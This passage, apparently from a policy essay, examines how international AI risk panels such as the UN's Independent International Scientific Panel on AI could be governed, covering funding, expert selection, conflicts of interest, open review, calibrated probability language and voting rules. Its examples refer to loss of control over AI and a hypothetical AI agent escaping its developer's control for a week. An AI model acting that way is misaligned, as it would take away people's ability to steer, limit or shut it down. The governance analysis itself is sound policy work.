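The best argument for government commissioning is that officials are more likely to use answers to questions they asked. But under the IPCC's process any government can stall the work, so an AI body would need a standing mandate and the freedom to choose its own timing. The UN Panel already has much of this, since it must report every year and can issue briefs on subjects it selects. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much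 more capable system or a new kind of attack, should trigger updates to risk models, and the same principle would suit the panel's briefs.

Funding also needs protection. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a UN University brief (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025), compares several panels. The UN committee on the effects of radiation has lasted seven decades on the UN's regular budget, while the IPCC depends partly on voluntary donors. The UN Panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular report. They also want a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which is part of a UN office with its own AI policies.

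Whoever writes the mandate can still exclude subjects. The General Assembly barred the UN Panel from considering military uses of AI, so the Panel does not assess autonomous weapons. The Panel has also set aside chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. Another assessment will have to cover these subjects.

### Author selection

Like the IPCC, the UN Panel balances regions and genders but does not deliberately bring in people from opposing camps. If 40 experts from every region broadly share one view of AI risk, their agreement does not show that anyone learned from an opponent. Tucker and colleagues suspect that the preliminary report's priorities follow the research interests of some prominent members. They do not question those members' integrity, but they want the Panel to explain how it ranked its subjects.

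The selectors could ask every candidate for a few numerical estimates, such as the probability of a serious loss of control within five years. They could then choose members whose answers cover most of the range among qualified candidates. Some candidates might exaggerate to seem distinctive, so the selectors would also have to read what each candidate had published before applying.

People disagree most about what role company employees should have. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommend that the main expert committee exclude anyone who works for a company or government or earns substantial consulting income from one. Former employees could serve. Each working group of 15 to 20 people could include up to three with ties to industry or civil society, and a separate council would represent companies. Velasco and colleagues put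 more weight on bringing in private-sector expertise, because most AI innovation happens in the private sector, but they would still manage conflicts of interest.

By Oweke's count, four of the UN Panel's 40 members have their main job at a big US technology firm. That is one in ten, less than Morse and colleagues would allow in a working group but more than they would allow on the main committee. A complete ban would exclude people who know how developers test their systems. It would also protect less than it appears to, since industry pays for much academic research on AI.

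Morse and colleagues propose an industry council that would include firms that use AI but don't develop it, which is the more useful part of their plan. Companies that bought CFCs helped keep producers honest on the ozone panels, and a hospital or bank that relies on an AI system has a similar interest in knowing whether it works. Company experts could answer technical questions in a working group but leave the room when the group judges their employer's safeguards.

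Any such arrangement requires everyone to declare their interests. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, while at the IPCC a committee reviews declarations confidentially. The agency's model suits AI better, because so many experts have worked for AI companies or received money from them.

### Open review with published replies

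None of the proposals includes an objection to open review, and Tucker and colleagues ask the UN Panel to publish its responses to expert feedback. The Panel may still do this, since it describes its preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation. In 2024, the safety report had no procedure for considering public comments.

The IPCC's eight-week expert review would fit into a yearly cycle, although its full sequence of drafts would not. The review would be harder to apply to a brief on something that happened a few weeks ago. Oweke notes that the UN Panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its yearly reports. The Panel could publish a brief at once, invite comments for eight weeks, and then issue a corrected version with its replies to the comments. Both versions would need clear labels so that readers could tell them apart.

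Open review would also need to allow for evidence that companies will not publish. Pouget and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary, possibly a government AI safety institute, collect data from companies and remove or combine the sensitive parts. The workshop participants favoured several levels of access. The public would learn the main conclusions of a risk model, while trusted technical bodies would see the detailed scenarios. Restricting access to the scenarios would also keep attackers from using them as a plan.

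Companies need a reason to cooperate. Some workshop participants wanted legal protection for those who disclose a risk in good faith before they have fixed it. They also cited NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety, which was set up when companies hesitated to share data with regulators. A voluntary system will still miss whatever a company most wants to hide, so governments may have to require some disclosures.

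A panel that uses confidential evidence cannot publish full replies to every comment, but it can tell readers that such evidence changed a finding and in which direction.

### Calibrated language

Bommasani and Tucker and colleagues both see value in calibrated language, and a brief on the OpenAI incident from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows why. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. According to the announcement, the Panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that systems will stay controllable. That position is reasonable, but someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% could both agree with it.

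AI risk assessment would need more than the IPCC's vocabulary. Bommasani believes the IPCC's terms let authors report uncertainty without forcing an artificial consensus, but the terms' overlapping probability ranges can also hide how far the authors' estimates differ. This problem would be worse in AI, where Bommasani says experts disagree most about extreme risks.

An AI body should publish the spread of its members' individual estimates. Each question it puts to them must name an event and a date, because two people who call a loss of control "unlikely" may have different events in mind. The body should also state whether each figure is a best guess or a lower bound. Some workshop participants thought that many current risk models give only a lower bound, since they cover only a few of the ways things could go wrong. A lower bound is useful for comparing safeguards, but it is dangerous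 to treat it as proof that a system is safe.

Numbers can also suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Jackson and colleagues warn that small changes in poorly supported assumptions can produce large changes in a model's output. An AI panel could address this by publishing the range of results that different assumptions produce. It could also make forecasts for the next six or twelve months and score them publicly. If events it calls "likely" happen only 40% of the time, readers will know to discount the word. Repeated failure in short-term forecasts would be a good reason to doubt the panel's estimates of catastrophe, though success would not prove them sound.

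### Line-by-line approval

Pouget and colleagues make the best case for letting governments review the text. They want scientists and policymakers to write the UN assessment together, because working towards agreement builds relationships and a willingness to act. They accept that this process would be slow and could weaken the findings, so they would give governments no say in the text of the yearly report.

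Velasco and colleagues list much the same costs for the IPCC and conclude that an independent panel was the right choice for AI. Velasco heads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the Panel's secretariat, so she is partly assessing her own office's project. But the timetable supports their conclusion. The UN Panel issued its brief on the OpenAI incident within the same summer, and governments could hardly have met in time to approve it.

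An independent text can also fail to persuade governments. More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agricultural science between 2005 and 2008. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected the result, which criticised industrial farming. Velasco and colleagues attribute the rejection to economic interests and entrenched policy positions, and both are common in AI as well.

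Government approval could work if it came after publication. The authors would release their full text on their own schedule. Every two or three years, governments would meet to decide which of perhaps 20 main findings they accept as a basis for negotiations. They could refuse to endorse a finding but could not delete it. Governments might feel less ownership of a text they had not helped to write, but the authors would not have to drop sentences to meet an approval deadline.

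### The consensus rule

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop saw the appeal of a body like the IPCC that compares independently built risk models. They worried that the IPCC's consensus rule leaves it open to pressure from governments that want conservative estimates, and expected AI developers and their governments to put the same pressure on a similar body for AI. That concern is sound, but the participants went too far in also blaming the rule for reports that understate the pace of climate change, since the IPCC's temperature projections have done well.

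Bommasani wants consensus among scientists and proposes that the NeurIPS conference organise it. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, far more than any panel could include. A standing group would work through the year on narrow technical questions, such as which tests of AI systems are reliable, or whether the computing power used to train a model is a good guide to its risk. The ozone panels succeeded with questions like these. However, NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money, and many of its researchers may not want it to enter politics. Bommasani also concedes that focusing on consensus can lead scientists to play down extreme possibilities.

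Morse and colleagues propose that the General Assembly elect a council of 40 states, which could change the experts' text only by a two-thirds vote. Any state could add a footnote of dissent. Morse and colleagues argue that requiring unanimity would be too slow for a yearly report, and that the General Assembly already decides its most important questions by a two-thirds majority.

The experts on the main committee would still have to reach consensus among themselves. Morse and colleagues soften this requirement with a norm that the report should include every credible position. Without that norm, their plan would move the veto from governments to individual experts.

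### Four objections out of thirty

A hypothetical case shows how much the rule matters. Suppose an assessment body has 30 member governments, and its authors write that there is a 10% chance that an AI agent will escape its developer's control for more than a week within the next five years. Twenty-six governments accept the sentence, but four object that nobody can justify the number.

Under unanimity, a single objection can block the wording. The authors have no past record to cite, so they are in a weaker position than the scientists who defended the carbon budget. Late at night, the chair suggests writing that a loss of control "cannot be excluded", and all 30 governments agree. The final text omits the probability and the time limit, as well as the fact that 26 governments had accepted both.

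With a two-thirds vote, the result depends on what happens if the vote fails. If the sentence needs 20 votes to get in, it passes by 26 to 4, and the objectors would need seven more allies to stop it. If it stays in unless 20 governments vote to change it, as under Morse and colleagues' rule, the objectors would need 16 more. The difference is decisive if the opposition grows to 12. If every government votes, the outcomes are:

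| Rule | Objectors needed to remove the sentence | With 4 objectors | With 12 objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1 | Removed or weakened | Removed or weakened |
| Two-thirds needed to include it | 11 | Stays | Removed |
| Two-thirds needed to change it | 20 | Stays | Stays |
| Authors' text with recorded dissent | No number is enough | Stays, with 4 dissents | Stays, with 12 dissents |

Morse and colleagues' plan has two gaps. First, their council must also approve the complete report by two-thirds, or 27 of 40 states, so 14 states could hold up the whole report over a sentence they did not have the votes to change. The plan should let the experts publish anyway and label the text as unapproved. Second, a large majority could overrule the experts on a matter of fact. In the invented case, 20 governments could vote to replace 10% with 1%. IPCC authors can refuse a change that contradicts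 their chapters, and experts would need the same power under any voting rule.

If the authors' text stands with recorded dissent, the sentence is published unchanged, with the four governments' objections beside it. Each objection should include reasons. For example, two of the governments might put the chance below 1% and explain why, while the other two argue that no figure is justified. Readers then know what the authors think, who disagrees, and what the dispute is about. A government with no serious argument might stay silent, since IPCC delegations dislike being named in footnotes.

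This rule has a real drawback, because the 26 other governments have not committed themselves to anything. It also matters who the four are. According to the UN Panel's preliminary report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. If both were among the four, the 26 governments that accepted the sentence could have at most about 10% between them. The governments best placed to act on the finding would then have rejected it, even though a vote of 26 to 4 would look like overwhelming agreement.

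Requiring unanimity would at least force the others to keep talking to those two governments. But the agreed sentence would probably be too vague to commit them to anything. Recording dissent is therefore the better default for a scientific text. Negotiators can seek the major powers' agreement separately, when they can consult both the authors' estimate and the objections.

### Measuring belief change from the first meeting

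A body that assesses AI risk could find out whether its members learn from each other, which nobody appears to have done for the IPCC. Bommasani proposes surveying researchers before and after a debate at NeurIPS. A good study of a panel would need more rounds of surveys and a comparison group, but it would still be cheap.

An independent research team should question every new member, government adviser and company expert before the first meeting. Ten or twelve questions would be enough, each answered with a probability or another number. It should be possible to check most of the answers within two years, such as whether agents will complete a given kind of task or whether outside testers will defeat a certain safeguard within a week. A few questions should cover the long-term risks that divide the camps. Further questions about values, such as how much risk is worth taking, would help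 the team identify the camps and distinguish changes in priorities from changes in factual beliefs.

The team would repeat the questions after each report and again a year after people leave the panel, each time asking what had changed their minds and who had supplied the argument. It would put the same questions to unsuccessful candidates with similar backgrounds and starting views, and to a group that gets the panel's briefings but never meets people from the other camp. The team could then compare the groups on the weight-on-evidence measure, using figures it fixed beforehand.

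AI's speed is an advantage here, because many forecasts will soon prove right or wrong. The team can score each one by its squared error:

error = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a member raises an estimate from 20% to 60% after talking to an opponent. The squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.16 if the event happens and rises from 0.04 to 0.36 if it does not. The member has moved closer to the opponent in both cases, but the forecast improved only in the first. One event is weak evidence, so the team would average the errors over many questions and people.

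The small number of participants will limit what the comparison can detect. If changes in people's answers to a question have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, comparing 40 members with 40 outsiders would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if it were at least about 13 points. Including 100 people who contributed to the safety report, and 100 more outsiders, would lower that threshold to about 7 points. The two AI bodies should therefore use the same questions, so that their results can be combined.

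A survey can no longer capture the views that the UN Panel's present members held before they began working together in March 2026. It could still record their views before the comprehensive report of 2027, and the next members, who should start in 2029, could answer before they meet. Surveys of new contributors to the safety report could begin sooner.

The team should publish the results for each group but keep individual answers confidential, even from the panel's chairs and secretariat. Otherwise company experts and government advisers may repeat the positions of their employers or ministries. Some will do so anyway. The team could check for this by comparing experts' private answers with their organisations' public statements, and any gap between the two would also be useful to know about.
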